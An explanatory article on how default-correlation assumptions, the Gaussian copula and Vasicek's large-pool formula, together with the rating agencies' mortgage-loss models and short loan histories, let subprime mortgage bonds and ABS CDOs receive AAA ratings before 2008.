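# Correlation assumptions behind the AAA ratings of mortgage-backed securities and CDOs before 2008

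## What were these securities, and what did a AAA rating say about them?

A residential mortgage-backed security (RMBS) is a bond whose holders receive the payments on a pool of home loans. In the years before 2008, American lenders and investment banks issued trillions of dollars of these bonds, many of them backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit histories. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch graded the bonds for credit risk, the risk that investors would not receive what the issuer had promised. Most of the bonds by value received the top grade, AAA (Moody's writes it Aaa). Banks also pooled lower-graded mortgage bonds and issued a second layer of securities backed by them, called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). Most of that second layer also received AAA grades. House prices began to fall in 2006, many borrowers defaulted, and from July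 2007 the agencies downgraded these securities in large numbers.

No subprime mortgage would have received a AAA rating on its own. The securities' AAA ratings depended on how bankers divided the losses among investors and on an assumption about correlation, the tendency of debts in a pool to default together.

### From a mortgage to a bond

Before the 1970s, a bank that made a home loan usually kept it until the borrower paid it off. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Securitization and the Mortgage Crisis* (2010), a background paper by the staff of the official US inquiry, describes the chain that replaced this arrangement. A lender, called the originator, makes the loan and sells it. A sponsor, often an investment bank, buys many such loans and transfers them to a special purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that exists to hold them. The vehicle sells bonds to investors and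 pays those investors from the borrowers' interest and principal payments.

If every investor held an equal share of the pool, every share would carry the average risk of the loans, as Coval, Jurek and Stafford explain in *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2009). Sponsors therefore issued tranches, which are ranked claims on the pool. Cash goes to the senior tranches first and the junior ones last, while losses fall on the most junior tranche first and then on the next one up. A tranche's attachment point is the fraction of the pool that must be lost before that tranche begins to lose money.

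*Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008) examines one deal, GSAMP Trust 2006-NC2. Goldman Sachs arranged it in 2006 from about $881 million of subprime loans made by the lender New Century. Goldman disclosed in the prospectus that it expected a substantial portion of the loans to be exceptions to New Century's lending guidelines. S&P and Moody's agreed on the grade of every tranche they rated. The last column below gives the interest each tranche initially paid above LIBOR, a benchmark rate for loans between banks.

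| S&P grade | Starts to lose at pool losses of | Wiped out at pool losses of | Interest above LIBOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA (five classes) | 20.65% | 100% | 0.07–0.24% |
| AA+ to A− (six classes) | 6.55% | 20.65% | 0.30–0.46% |
| BBB+ | 5.15% | 6.55% | 0.90% |
| BBB | 3.90% | 5.15% | 1.00% |
| BBB− | 3.10% | 3.90% | 2.05% |
| BB+ and BB | 1.40% | 3.10% | 2.50% |
| Unrated | 0% | 1.40% | What is left over |

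If the pool loses 4.5% of its principal, every claim below BBB is wiped out. The BBB tranche covers losses from 3.90% to 5.15%, so it loses 0.60 of its 1.25 percentage points, or 48% of its investors' money. Investors in the tranches above it are paid in full. A loss of about this size was plausible. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission cites a typical subprime deal with an expected loss of 4%.

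The BBB investors had a second cushion, called excess spread. The New Century borrowers paid 8.30% interest on average, while the vehicle's own interest and running costs came to about 6.2%, and the difference absorbed losses before any tranche lost principal. According to Ashcraft and Schuermann, dealers estimated that with this help a pool could lose about 9% before the average BBB− bond lost its first dollar. But the BBB tranche was only 1.25% of the pool, so once losses reached it, a small further increase could wipe it out.

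The thin middle slices, called mezzanine tranches and rated around BBB, were also the hardest to sell. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie drew on interviews with 77 people in these markets for *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (2011). One of them told him that sponsors could easily sell AAA tranches "to people who don't want to think". Mezzanine buyers asked for the records of individual loans, took up to a week to study them, and could insist on changes to the pool before buying. Some had built their own models of mortgage default. The bottom tranche often stayed with the sponsor or went to a hedge fund.

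Investors from many countries bought securities across the whole range. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission traced the investors in another subprime deal, CMLTI 2006-NC2. They included Fannie Mae (the government-sponsored mortgage company), many international banks, many CDOs, and structured investment vehicles, which are funds that borrow short-term to buy longer-term bonds.

### From BBB tranches to an ABS CDO

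CDOs solved the sponsors' problem with the BBB slice. A CDO issues tranches against a pool of bonds, loans or other tranches. When the pool consists of asset-backed securities, the wider class to which RMBS belong, the result is an ABS CDO. Its manager buys BBB tranches from many RMBS, and the vehicle issues a new ladder of claims against them, with AAA at the top once more. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010) gives proportions for a typical deal at each stage, which fit into one line:

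> Subprime mortgages → RMBS (80% AAA, 15% AA and A, **3% BBB**, 2% BB and equity) → BBB tranches of many RMBS → ABS CDO (**76% AAA**, 14% AA and A, 6% BBB, 4% equity)

"Equity" here means the bottom claim, which takes the first losses. On these proportions, $100 of mortgages yields $80 of AAA bonds and $3 of BBB bonds, and the CDO turns $2.28 of that $3 into further AAA bonds. That adds little to the original $80, but it came from the BBB bonds, which sponsors had struggled to sell.

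The trade was profitable because BBB bonds carried higher interest than AAA bonds, so a bank could fill a pool with BBB bonds, finance most of it by selling AAA bonds, and keep most of the difference. Issuance of ABS CDOs rose from a little over $20 billion in 2001 to $307.7 billion in 2006, according to figures collected by MacKenzie, and by 2004 subprime RMBS commonly made up three-quarters or more of the pool. The agencies accepted the second round of AAA ratings because they thought the mix of bonds gave protection. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, they believed that if one security went bad, the second had "only a very small chance" of doing so at the same time.

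### The agencies and the uses of their grades

John Moody published his first grades, of railroad bonds, in 1909, and the firms that became S&P and Fitch followed within fifteen years. For decades investors paid for the agencies' opinions by subscription. In the 1970s the agencies began charging the bond's issuer, who also chose which agencies to hire. How far those fees affected the grades is disputed. By 2007 Moody's and S&P were each grading over 90% of new RMBS and Fitch about 40%. These shares total more than 100% because most deals had grades from more than one agency.

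Regulation gave a high rating a value apart from any information in it. US bank regulators had used ratings since 1931, when they stopped banks from carrying publicly traded bonds below BBB at book value. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission tied broker-dealers' capital requirements to the ratings of their bonds and recognized Moody's, S&P and Fitch as the agencies whose ratings would count. A 2001 rule also tied banks' capital requirements to the ratings of the RMBS and other asset-backed securities they held. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a bank needed five times as much capital against a BBB security, and ten times as much against a BB security, as against the same amount of AAA or AA. Capital is expensive, so a bank had good reason to prefer the AAA tranche even at a lower interest rate.

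Other rules used ratings to limit who could buy a security at all. Money market funds could hold only securities in the top two short-term grades, or unrated ones of comparable quality. From 1989, pension funds could buy asset-backed securities rated A or higher. Private mandates set similar limits. In a survey that MacKenzie cites, 74% of US fund managers worked under a minimum-grade requirement.

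### What the letters measured

S&P graded a bond on its default probability, the chance that it would fail to pay in full within a stated period. A default that cost investors a few cents on the dollar counted the same as one that cost them everything. Fitch also started from default probability, though Ashcraft and Schuermann note that its grades for structured products took some account of how much investors would recover. Moody's graded expected loss:

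expected loss = default probability × share of the investment lost if default occurs

A bond that has a 1% chance of default, and would repay 60% of its value if it defaulted, has an expected loss of 0.4%. To receive Aaa from Moody's, a bond needed an expected loss below 0.0016% over five years, or $16 on a $1 million holding. For Baa2, Moody's equivalent of BBB, the limit was 0.869%, or $8,690.

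Moody's called these limits "idealized", and they were stricter than its own experience with companies. In its records, the five-year default rate of Aaa companies was 0.078%. If investors lost half their money in each of those defaults, the expected loss would be 0.039%, about 24 times the Aaa limit. The limits are therefore better read as targets than as a summary of how Aaa bonds had performed.

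Fitch's model for rating CDOs used benchmarks from its study of historical corporate defaults. Fitch put the ten-year default probability at 0.19% for a AAA bond and 3.74% for a BBB bond. A AAA tranche cut from a pool of BBB bonds therefore had to be about one-twentieth as likely to default as the bonds backing it. S&P told investors in 2007 that a AAA securitized issue should have the same credit quality as a AAA corporate bond, so mortgage securities were meant to meet the same standard.

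The agencies insisted that their ratings only ranked bonds from safer to riskier, but they also published default rates for each rating, and many readers took the ratings as probabilities of default.

Probabilities this small are hard to check. Moody's reported that an average of 0.073% of investment-grade issuers (those rated Baa3 or better), or about seven in 10,000, defaulted each year between 1983 and 2006. Ashcraft and Schuermann point out that if eleven in 10,000 default one year, an observer can hardly tell whether the ratings were wrong or the year was unlucky.

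### Default correlation and the two-bond example

Roughly 60% of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate issues, according to Fitch figures that Coval and colleagues cite. Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of RMBS and $736 billion of ABS CDOs. By value, it gave its top rating, Aaa, to 90% of the RMBS and 84% of the CDOs.

Tranching can produce safe bonds on this scale only if the debts in a pool do not all default together. Coval and colleagues show why with a pool of two bonds, each of which pays $1 or, with a probability of 10%, nothing. A vehicle holds both bonds and issues two claims of $1 each. The junior claim fails if either bond defaults, while the senior claim fails only if both do.

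The chance that both default depends on their default correlation, the correlation between the two yes-or-no events. If *p* is the default probability of each bond and *p*(both) is the probability that both default, then:

default correlation = (*p*(both) − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

Two independent bonds would default together with probability *p*², so the numerator is the amount by which the actual probability of joint default exceeds *p*². The denominator is the largest that excess can be, which occurs when the bonds always default together. A correlation of 0 therefore means that the bonds default independently, and a correlation of 1 means that either both default or neither does.

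When *p* is 10%, the formula becomes *p*(both) = 1% + 9% × correlation. The table shows the result for four correlations, along with the Fitch grade whose benchmark is closest to the senior claim's risk if the 10% is treated as a ten-year probability.

| Default correlation | Senior claim fails | Junior claim fails | Nearest Fitch grade for the senior claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 19.0% | AA |
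| 0.1 | 1.9% | 18.1% | A |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 16.3% | BBB |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | BB+ |

The bonds are the same in every row. An analyst who assumes independence would grade the senior claim AA, and one who assumes perfect correlation would grade it BB+, the same as the bonds themselves. The two failure rates in each row add up to 20%, because correlation leaves the pool's average loss unchanged and only moves risk between the junior and the senior investor. Someone who looks only at the average loss can therefore miss an error about correlation.

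A larger pool strengthens the effect. With three independent bonds and three claims, the senior claim fails 0.1% of the time, which is within Fitch's AAA benchmark, and the middle claim fails 2.8% of the time. Two-thirds of the money is now in claims that are safer than any of the bonds.

An ABS CDO applies the same method to the junior claims left over from earlier pools. In a simplified example, Coval and colleagues take the junior claim from a two-bond pool, which fails 19% of the time, and combine it with the junior claim from a second such pool. They then divide the pair into a new junior and a new senior claim. If all four bonds are independent, the new senior claim fails only 3.6% of the time. If the two original junior claims always fail together, the new senior claim fails 19% of the time, as often as they do.

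## How can an assumed correlation turn BBB bonds into AAA bonds?

For two bonds, one joint probability is enough to work out the risk of each tranche. A pool of 100 bonds can end in 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of default and survival, and no historical record could show how often each one occurs. Banks and rating agencies therefore used a model called the Gaussian copula, which derives all of these probabilities from each bond's own default probability and an assumption about correlation. A copula joins separate probability distributions into one joint distribution, and the Gaussian copula does this with the normal distribution, or bell curve. Its simplest version links the bonds through a single common factor.

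### One common factor

In the model, each bond *i* has a hidden score, *X*ᵢ, which stands for the borrower's financial health at the end of the period. The bond defaults if the score is too low:

> *X*ᵢ = √*ρ* · *M* + √(1 − *ρ*) · *e*ᵢ
>
> Bond *i* defaults if *X*ᵢ < Φ⁻¹(*p*)

*M* is the common factor, such as the state of the economy, and has the same value for every bond in the pool. The term *e*ᵢ is the random factor that affects only bond *i*. *M* and all the *e*ᵢ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The number *ρ* (rho), between 0 and 1, is the asset correlation.

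Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below *z*. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹(*p*), is the level below which a draw falls with probability *p*. For a BBB bond with Fitch's ten-year default probability of 3.74%, that level is −1.78.

The square roots give the common part of each score a variance of *ρ* and the individual part a variance of 1 − *ρ*. These add up to 1, so each score is a standard normal draw and falls below the threshold with probability *p*, whatever the value of *ρ*. Two bonds share only the *M* term, so the correlation between their scores is *ρ*. An analyst can therefore change the correlation without changing the default risk of any single bond.

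The model becomes easy to solve once *M* is fixed. The only thing that still varies from bond to bond is *e*ᵢ, and those draws are independent, so the defaults are independent too. Rearranging the default condition gives each bond's default probability for a given *M*:

> *p*(*M*) = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √*ρ* · *M*) / √(1 − *ρ*) )

With *p* at 3.74% and *ρ* at 0.3, a BBB bond has a 1.7% chance of default in an average economy (*M* = 0). The chance falls to 0.3% when *M* is one standard deviation above average, but rises to 7.0% when *M* is one below and 20.6% when it is two below. The bonds default together because they all become riskier in the same bad economies.

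### Vasicek's formula for a large pool

The probability theorist Oldrich Vasicek found what this implies for a pool of very many bonds. Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, derives the result in two steps. First, with *M* fixed, the bonds behave like a large number of independent coin tosses, so the share that defaults settles at *p*(*M*). Individual luck averages out, and the pool's loss depends on *M* alone. Second, more than a fraction *x* of the bonds defaults whenever *M* is low enough to push *p*(*M*) above *x*. Solving for that value of *M*, and taking the probability that a standard normal draw falls below it, gives:

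> Probability that more than a fraction *x* defaults = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √(1 − *ρ*) · Φ⁻¹(*x*)) / √*ρ* )

If investors recover nothing from a defaulted bond, this is also the probability that a tranche attached at *x* loses money.

When *ρ* is close to 0, the share of defaults is almost always close to *p*. As *ρ* rises, very small and very large losses both become more likely. Above 0.5 the distribution is U-shaped, with most of the probability near the two ends. As *ρ* approaches 1, the pool behaves like a single bond.

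Large losses are far more common than they would be if the pool's losses followed a normal distribution. Vasicek gives the example of a large loan portfolio with a default probability of 1% and an asset correlation of 0.4. To have a 99.9% chance of surviving, a lender needs enough capital to cover losses of about 32% of the portfolio. If losses were normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation, the figure would be below 10%.

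### A worked example with BBB bonds

Consider a very large pool of BBB bonds, each with a ten-year default probability of 3.74% and no recovery after default. A tranche cut from the pool needs a failure probability of no more than 0.19% to match Fitch's figure for AAA. At an asset correlation of 0.3, an attachment point of 40.7% just achieves this. The inputs are Φ⁻¹(3.74%) = −1.782, Φ⁻¹(40.7%) = −0.235, √0.3 = 0.548 and √0.7 = 0.837, so:

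> (−1.782 + 0.837 × 0.235) / 0.548 = −2.89, and Φ(−2.89) = 0.19%

The tranche loses money only if *M* is at least 2.89 standard deviations below average. The remaining 59.3% of the pool can be sold as AAA, even though every bond in the pool is rated BBB.

The table shows what happens to the same tranche at other correlations. The last column gives the largest share of the pool that would qualify as AAA if the sponsor could move the attachment point.

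| Asset correlation | Tranche above 40.7% loses money | Nearest Fitch grade | Expected loss above 40.7%, per $100 of pool | Expected loss below 40.7%, per $100 of pool | Share of pool that could be AAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Under 0.0001% | AAA | $0.00 | $3.74 | 82% |
| 0.3 | 0.19% | AAA | $0.01 | $3.73 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 1.1% | AA− | $0.15 | $3.59 | 35% |
| 0.8 | 3.0% | BBB+ | $0.78 | $2.96 | 4% |

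At a correlation of 0.8, the tranche is barely safer than the bonds behind it, even though more than 40% of the pool absorbs losses first. The assumed correlation also determines how much AAA debt a sponsor can create. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the AAA share of the same pool from about a third to more than four-fifths.

The two expected-loss columns add up to $3.74 in every row because, as in the two-bond example, correlation only moves losses between junior and senior investors. In the formula, the average of *p*(*M*) over all values of *M* is always *p*.

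Higher correlation also means fewer defaults in a typical decade, because defaults are concentrated in a few terrible ones. At a correlation of 0.3, half of all decades would see fewer than 1.7% of the bonds default, less than half the average rate. At 0.5, half would see fewer than 0.6% default. A short run of low losses is therefore weak evidence that correlation is low.

Real pools differed from the example in two ways. First, investors usually recovered something after a default. If they recovered half, defaults of 40.7% would cost the pool only about 20%, and nearly 80% of it could be AAA at the same correlation. Second, real pools were finite, so Vasicek's adjustment replaces *ρ* with *ρ* + *δ*(1 − *ρ*), where *δ* is the sum of the squared portfolio weights. For 100 equal bonds, *δ* is 0.01, which raises the effective correlation from 0.3 to 0.307 and the tranche's failure probability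 from 0.19% to 0.21%. To offset this, the sponsor would need to raise the attachment point to about 41.5%. If those 100 bonds were independent, an attachment point of 10% would be enough.

The assumed default probability matters just as much. *A Generalized Single Factor Model of Portfolio Credit Risk* points out that the single-factor model treats each borrower's default probability as fixed and known. If the bonds really belonged one step lower, at BBB−, their ten-year default probability would be 7.26% by Fitch's figures, and the tranche attached at 40.7% would fail with a probability of 1.1% at a correlation of 0.3. Assuming a correlation of 0.3 when the true value is 0.5 would have the same effect on the tranche.

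### Asset correlation and default correlation

An asset correlation of 0.3 is a correlation between hidden scores. The correlation between the defaults themselves is much smaller. In the BBB example, two bonds with an asset correlation of 0.3 both default with a probability of 0.449%. If they were independent, the figure would be 3.74% squared, or 0.140%. The formula for default correlation then gives:

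> (0.449% − 0.140%) / (3.74% × 96.26%) = 0.086

For the same bonds, an asset correlation of 0.5 implies a default correlation of 0.19, and an asset correlation of 0.8 implies one of 0.45. The default correlations are lower because two scores can fall together without both falling far enough to cause a default. Even with a default correlation of 0.086, if one bond defaults, the chance that the other does too rises from 3.74% to 12%.

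Confusing default correlation with asset correlation can make a rating much too high. If an analyst estimated a default correlation of 0.086 from historical records and entered it in the model as the asset correlation, the model would rate a tranche attaching at 16.5% as AAA. With the true asset correlation of 0.3, that tranche would fail 3.9% of the time, slightly more often than a single BBB bond.

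Default correlation also depends on the length of the period. Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, gives an example of two borrowers with an asset correlation of 0.1, whose default correlation is 0.021 over six months and 0.038 over a year. A default correlation therefore means little without the period and the default probabilities.

### From Merton to CreditMetrics

The idea that a borrower defaults when a hidden quantity falls too low came from the economist Robert Merton's 1974 model, in which a company defaults if its assets are worth less than its debts when those debts fall due. The hidden score in the copula model is the standardized change in the value of those assets, which is why *ρ* is called the "asset correlation".

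Merton's model covered one company at a time. According to *The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014), Vasicek extended it to many companies while working on a business plan. In 1983 Vasicek, who had worked at Wells Fargo, joined a new firm called Diversified Corporate Loans, which hoped to persuade banks to swap some of their loans for shares in a larger and more varied pool. To set fair terms, the firm had to know how likely the loans in the pool were to default together, but there were almost no data on this. Vasicek took the standard model of how asset values move and added the most familiar correlation structure, that of the normal distribution. The banks did not take up the swaps, but the model remained in use.

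Vasicek set out the one-factor model in a 1987 memo. *Limiting Loan Loss Probability Distribution* (1991), his confidential note at KMV, a credit-risk firm he had co-founded, presented the large-pool formula. The formula requires every loan to have the same default probability and every pair of borrowers the same correlation. These requirements were too restrictive for most practical work, so KMV reluctantly turned to computer simulation.

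J.P. Morgan did the same in CreditMetrics, the first widely used system of this kind, which it released with a detailed description in 1997. One of the people involved told MacKenzie that the bank wanted to promote the market for credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default. CreditMetrics let other banks measure how much risk the swaps removed.

In each run of such a simulation, the computer draws a set of correlated normal scores, one for each borrower, and compares each score with that borrower's default threshold. It then adds up the losses and records which tranches they reach. After many runs, the share in which a tranche loses money is the estimate of its default probability. When S&P introduced its own version in 2001, it reported that a desktop computer could complete 100,000 runs in about two and a half minutes. A tranche that just met the AAA figure in the BBB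 example would lose money in about 190 of those runs.

The simulation could handle borrowers of every kind, but users had to supply default probabilities and asset correlations. According to J.P. Morgan's *CreditMetrics Technical Document* (1997), the system accepted default probabilities from any source, including agency ratings. Asset correlations were harder to obtain, because nobody can observe the market value of all of a company's assets. Banks generally used the correlation between two companies' share prices instead. MacKenzie quotes a textbook's statement that this substitution had "no theoretical justification". Banks could at least make it for companies with listed shares, but a tranche of a mortgage-backed security has no share price.

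### Li and the timing of defaults

Vasicek's model and CreditMetrics both gave the probability that a borrower would default within a single period, but not the date of the default. Traders in credit derivatives, contracts whose payments depend on defaults, needed the dates as well. In the late 1990s David X. Li, a statistician with actuarial training, was working on such contracts at the Canadian bank CIBC.

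Actuaries already had a method for a similar problem. A joint annuity pays until both spouses have died. The death of one spouse raises the other's risk of dying, an effect known as broken-heart syndrome, but insurers usually priced these annuities as if the two deaths were independent. Three researchers, one of whom had taught with Li, used copulas to model the effect and found that accounting for it lowered the value of a joint annuity by about 5%.

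Li treated a company's default like a death. The central variable in his 2000 paper is the time until default, and his method has three steps:

1. For each borrower, use market prices to estimate the probability of default by every future date.
2. Draw correlated normal scores for all the borrowers, as in CreditMetrics.
3. Convert each score into a default date. A score at the lowest 5% of the bell curve, for example, becomes the date by which that borrower has a 5% chance of having defaulted.

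The first step works because investors demand extra interest on bonds that may default. If a bond pays 3 percentage points more than a safe one, and investors expect to recover half their money after a default, the extra interest covers their losses if about 6% of such bonds default each year. Li preferred estimates based on bond prices to the agencies' historical records. He argued that prices reflected news about the particular company, while the agencies reacted slowly, as they had in the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s.

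Default probabilities inferred from prices are usually higher than the rates investors actually expect, because part of the extra interest pays them for bearing risk. Vasicek therefore used one version of the loss distribution, based on actual default probabilities, to design tranches and estimate their chances of loss, and another, based on market prices, to value them.

One of Li's examples is a contract that pays $1 at the first default among five companies, if it happens within two years. Each company has a default rate of about 10% a year. The contract is worth 58 cents if the companies are independent and 16 cents if they always default together. A low correlation makes the contract worth more because five independent companies give the buyer five separate chances of a payment.

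Li also showed that CreditMetrics already used a Gaussian copula with the asset correlation as its parameter, though not under that name. His paper presents the copula as a choice, because the borrowers' individual default probabilities do not determine their joint distribution, and it lists several alternatives to the Gaussian. In an interview with Puccetti and Scherer (2018), published as *Copulas, credit portfolios, and the broken heart syndrome*, Li said that he had not specifically advocated the Gaussian copula. He thought it became popular because it was simple and its correlation had an economic meaning. Critics objected that the Gaussian copula understates the probability of extreme joint defaults, and some blamed Li's formula for the financial crisis.

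The rating agencies had less use for Li's addition than the traders did. They needed the probability that a tranche would fail over its life, which a one-period simulation could estimate. According to MacKenzie and Spears, S&P began to model the timing of defaults only in December 2005, and Fitch kept running its one-period model separately for each year.

### Correlation from market prices

Investment banks had to revalue their positions every day, so they wanted an up-to-date correlation figure. In 2003 and 2004 they created markets that could provide one. They defined standard lists of companies, most with 125 names, and traded insurance against slices of the losses on each list, such as the first 3% or the losses between 3% and 6%. A bank could take the companies' default probabilities from the prices of their credit default swaps, then try different correlations in the copula model until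 the model's price for a slice matched the market price.

Inferring a correlation from a slice's price often failed for the middle slices. As correlation rises, losses shift from the junior slices to the senior ones, so a middle slice first becomes riskier and then safer. In a simulation by Coval and colleagues, the expected payment on a middle slice fell until the default correlation reached 0.8 and then rose again. Two different correlations could therefore match the same price, and sometimes no correlation did.

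J.P. Morgan proposed a solution called base correlation. For the slice from 3% to 6%, a trader considers two slices that both start at zero, one ending at 3% and the other at 6%, and finds a correlation for each. A slice that starts at zero always becomes safer as correlation rises, so each price corresponds to at most one correlation. The method spread quickly through the investment banks, and one of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees said that the resulting model "fits the market exactly".

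The exact fit was weak evidence for the model because traders obtained it by using a different correlation for each slice. All the slices referred to the same companies, so a correct one-factor model should have matched every price with a single correlation. Li compared this with the pricing of stock options, where traders enter a different volatility for each contract to make the standard formula match the market. In both cases, the adjusted number is a convenient way to quote a price but may not measure anything real about the companies or shares.

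These markets covered company debt. According to MacKenzie, Moody's was the only agency that made much use of correlations inferred from prices, and it used them only alongside its older methods. Banks didn't launch a comparable market in tranches for mortgage bonds until February 2007, after the record year for ABS CDOs. The agencies had rated most of those CDOs before they could infer a correlation from such prices.

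## How were the mortgage bonds rated, and on how much history?

Each agency had one group that rated RMBS and another that rated CDOs. The RMBS analysts estimated how much a pool of mortgages would lose and how far losses might exceed that estimate, then worked out how much protection each bond needed. They did not use the Gaussian copula or enter a correlation figure in their models. MacKenzie describes correlation as absent from their work "at least in any explicit form".

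### From a list of loans to a AAA rating

Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's residential mortgage group until 2005, described its rating process to a Senate subcommittee in *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010). The process began with a "tape", a computer file from the bank that wanted the rating. A tape typically listed a thousand loans or more, sometimes over ten thousand, with at least 85 items of data on each. A statistical model estimated each loan's default probability from these data, especially the borrower's FICO score, a standard US credit score. It then combined these estimates to calculate how much loss protection each grade required, from AAA down to B. S&P did not verify the data. The issuer vouched for them and had to buy back any loan whose data turned out to be wrong.

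The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes Moody's method for subprime pools between 1996 and 2006 in more detail. It had five steps:

1. Estimate the pool's expected loss from the traits of the loans, such as credit scores and the size of the loans relative to the homes' values. Analysts raised or lowered the estimate according to the lender's quality and the outlook for local housing markets.
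2. Choose a standard deviation, which measures how far the actual loss might stray from the estimate. Large pools and pools spread over many regions received a lower one.
3. Draw a lognormal curve with that mean and standard deviation. This curve has a long tail on the right, so losses far above the average are possible but rare.
4. For each tranche, calculate the average loss beyond its protection, weighting every possible pool loss by its probability.
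5. Work out how much this would reduce the bond's yield, and compare the reduction with a schedule of limits for each grade.

A committee then discussed the result, could adjust it, and voted on the ratings.

The first step was sensitive to the size of the loans relative to the value of the homes. When Moody's raised the average loan-to-value ratio of one sample pool by ten percentage points, the pool's expected loss rose from 0.82% to 1.39%. For a riskier pool, it rose from 2.96% to 4.76%.

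The protection for each grade also depended on the standard deviation of the pool's losses. Suppose a pool has an expected loss of 4% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If its losses follow a lognormal curve, they have a 3.74% chance of exceeding 8.3% and a 0.19% chance of exceeding 14%. Those probabilities are Fitch's ten-year default figures for BBB and AAA. By that standard, a BBB bond must survive a stress scenario with about twice the expected loss, and a AAA bond must survive one with about three and a half times the expected loss.

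### The correlation inside the standard deviation

An analyst who chooses a standard deviation for a pool's losses also chooses a correlation, perhaps without noticing. For a pool of *n* equal loans, each with default probability *p*, loss after default *s* and default correlation *r* with every other loan:

> variance of the pool's loss = *s*² · *p*(1 − *p*) · (1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) · *r*)

A pool of 5,000 loans, each with a 10% chance of default and a 40% loss if it defaults, has an expected loss of 4%. If the loans were independent, the standard deviation of the pool's loss would be only 0.17 percentage points. A higher standard deviation implies that the loans tend to default together.

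The table applies Moody's five-year expected-loss limit for Aaa, 0.0016%, to this pool. It leaves out excess spread.

| Standard deviation of the pool's loss | Default correlation this implies | Protection needed for Aaa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.007 | 8% |
| 2 points | 0.028 | 17% |
| 3 points | 0.062 | 36% |

All three correlations look negligible, yet they decide whether 92% or 64% of the pool can be sold as Aaa.

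In 2003 Moody's introduced a model called Moody's Mortgage Metrics, or M3. Moody's used it at first for large prime loans and for Alt-A loans, which fall between prime and subprime. M3 calculated how every loan in a pool would perform in 1,250 economic scenarios, each with its own path for interest rates, state unemployment and state house prices. Nobody entered a correlation figure. The model produced correlation because all the loans in a pool faced the same scenario, so the scenarios had the same role as the common factor *M* in the copula model. House prices rose by about 4% a year on average in these scenarios. Such a model produces a lower correlation when fewer of its scenarios contain a large national fall in house prices.

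### The loan data

The agencies had only a short record to work from. Most experience with subprime loans dated from the mid-1990s onwards, when house prices were rising. Lenders began to rely on credit scores only in the 1990s. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009) found in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* that the databases of banks and rating agencies contained essentially no subprime loans from before 1998.

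Moody's generally bought no new loan data from 2002 to 2006. It rated subprime pools by comparing them with earlier pools until December 2006, when it introduced a subprime version of its M3 model. By then, lenders had made most of the loans that later failed.

S&P's 1996 model used about 250,000 loans, and according to Raiter its customers had to supply the records because S&P had none of its own. A new version in late 2002 or early 2003 used about 650,000 loans, and S&P collected records on 2.8 million for the version after that. (Other accounts put the two larger sets at 640,000 and 2.9 million.) By early 2004, a first analysis of the largest set suggested that the model in use underestimated the risk of some Alt-A and subprime loans, but S&P did not adjust the model until March 2005. Raiter's group asked for money to build the version based on the largest set in three successive budgets,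 and management refused each time without giving a reason. To Raiter's knowledge, S&P never put that version into use.

S&P's public account of its data was more reassuring. In a May 2006 report that Gerardi and colleagues quote, S&P described a database covering the loans in every RMBS it had rated since 1998. This does not contradict Raiter's complaint that S&P had the data but did not use them. The Senate subcommittee sided with the critics in its report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, which lists inaccurate models and inadequate resources among the causes of the wrong ratings.

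Raiter believes that, under the larger model, the worst loans would have needed so much protection that lenders might have stopped making them. That may be right for loans whose risk was already visible in 2004. But the extra loans came from the same rising market as the earlier ones, so they could not show how subprime borrowers would behave in a national fall in house prices. They also could not show whether lenders would keep choosing borrowers in the same way.

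### Had lending changed?

Rajan, Seru and Vig argue in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2009) that the growth of securitization changed how lenders chose borrowers. Lenders sold about 30% of new subprime loans into securitizations in 1997 and almost 85% by 2006. A lender that keeps a loan has good reason to find out whether the borrower is about to lose a job, or whether an appraiser has inflated the value of the home. Investors cannot verify such "soft" information, so they price a loan on its reported data, such as the credit score. A lender that plans to sell the loan therefore gains little from collecting soft information. If lenders stop collecting it, borrowers with the same reported data become riskier, and a model fitted to older loans predicts too few defaults.

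Rajan and colleagues tested this on securitized subprime home-purchase loans made between 1997 and 2006. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in the interest rates lenders charged in 1997, and almost 50% by 2006. This fits the idea that lenders had stopped using other information.

They then fitted a default model to loans from 1997–2000 and used it to predict what share of later loans would default within two years. For loans made in 2004, the model predicted about 6%, but 13.9% defaulted. The errors were larger for loans made in the next two years. The table shows how far the predictions from three versions of the model fell short, in percentage points.

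| Year of the loans | Fitted to 1997–2000 | Refitted with all earlier years | Refitted, with actual house-price growth added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

The last version used each state's actual price changes over the following two years, which no forecaster knew at the time. This removed about 40% of the remaining error for 2005 loans and 60% for 2006 loans.

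Two further results support the explanation. The errors were larger for borrowers with low credit scores, small down payments or little proof of income, for whom soft information matters most. When Rajan and colleagues applied the same method to poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, before the securitization boom, the average error was close to zero.

The error that remains after the house-price adjustment cannot be confidently attributed to worse lending alone. The model's estimate of the effect of prices came mostly from years in which they rose. Defaults climb much faster once borrowers owe more than their homes are worth, so the model could have underestimated the effect of a fall. That objection does not apply to loans made from 2001 to 2004, because national prices did not fall in the two years after they were made. The model still predicted too few defaults for those loans.

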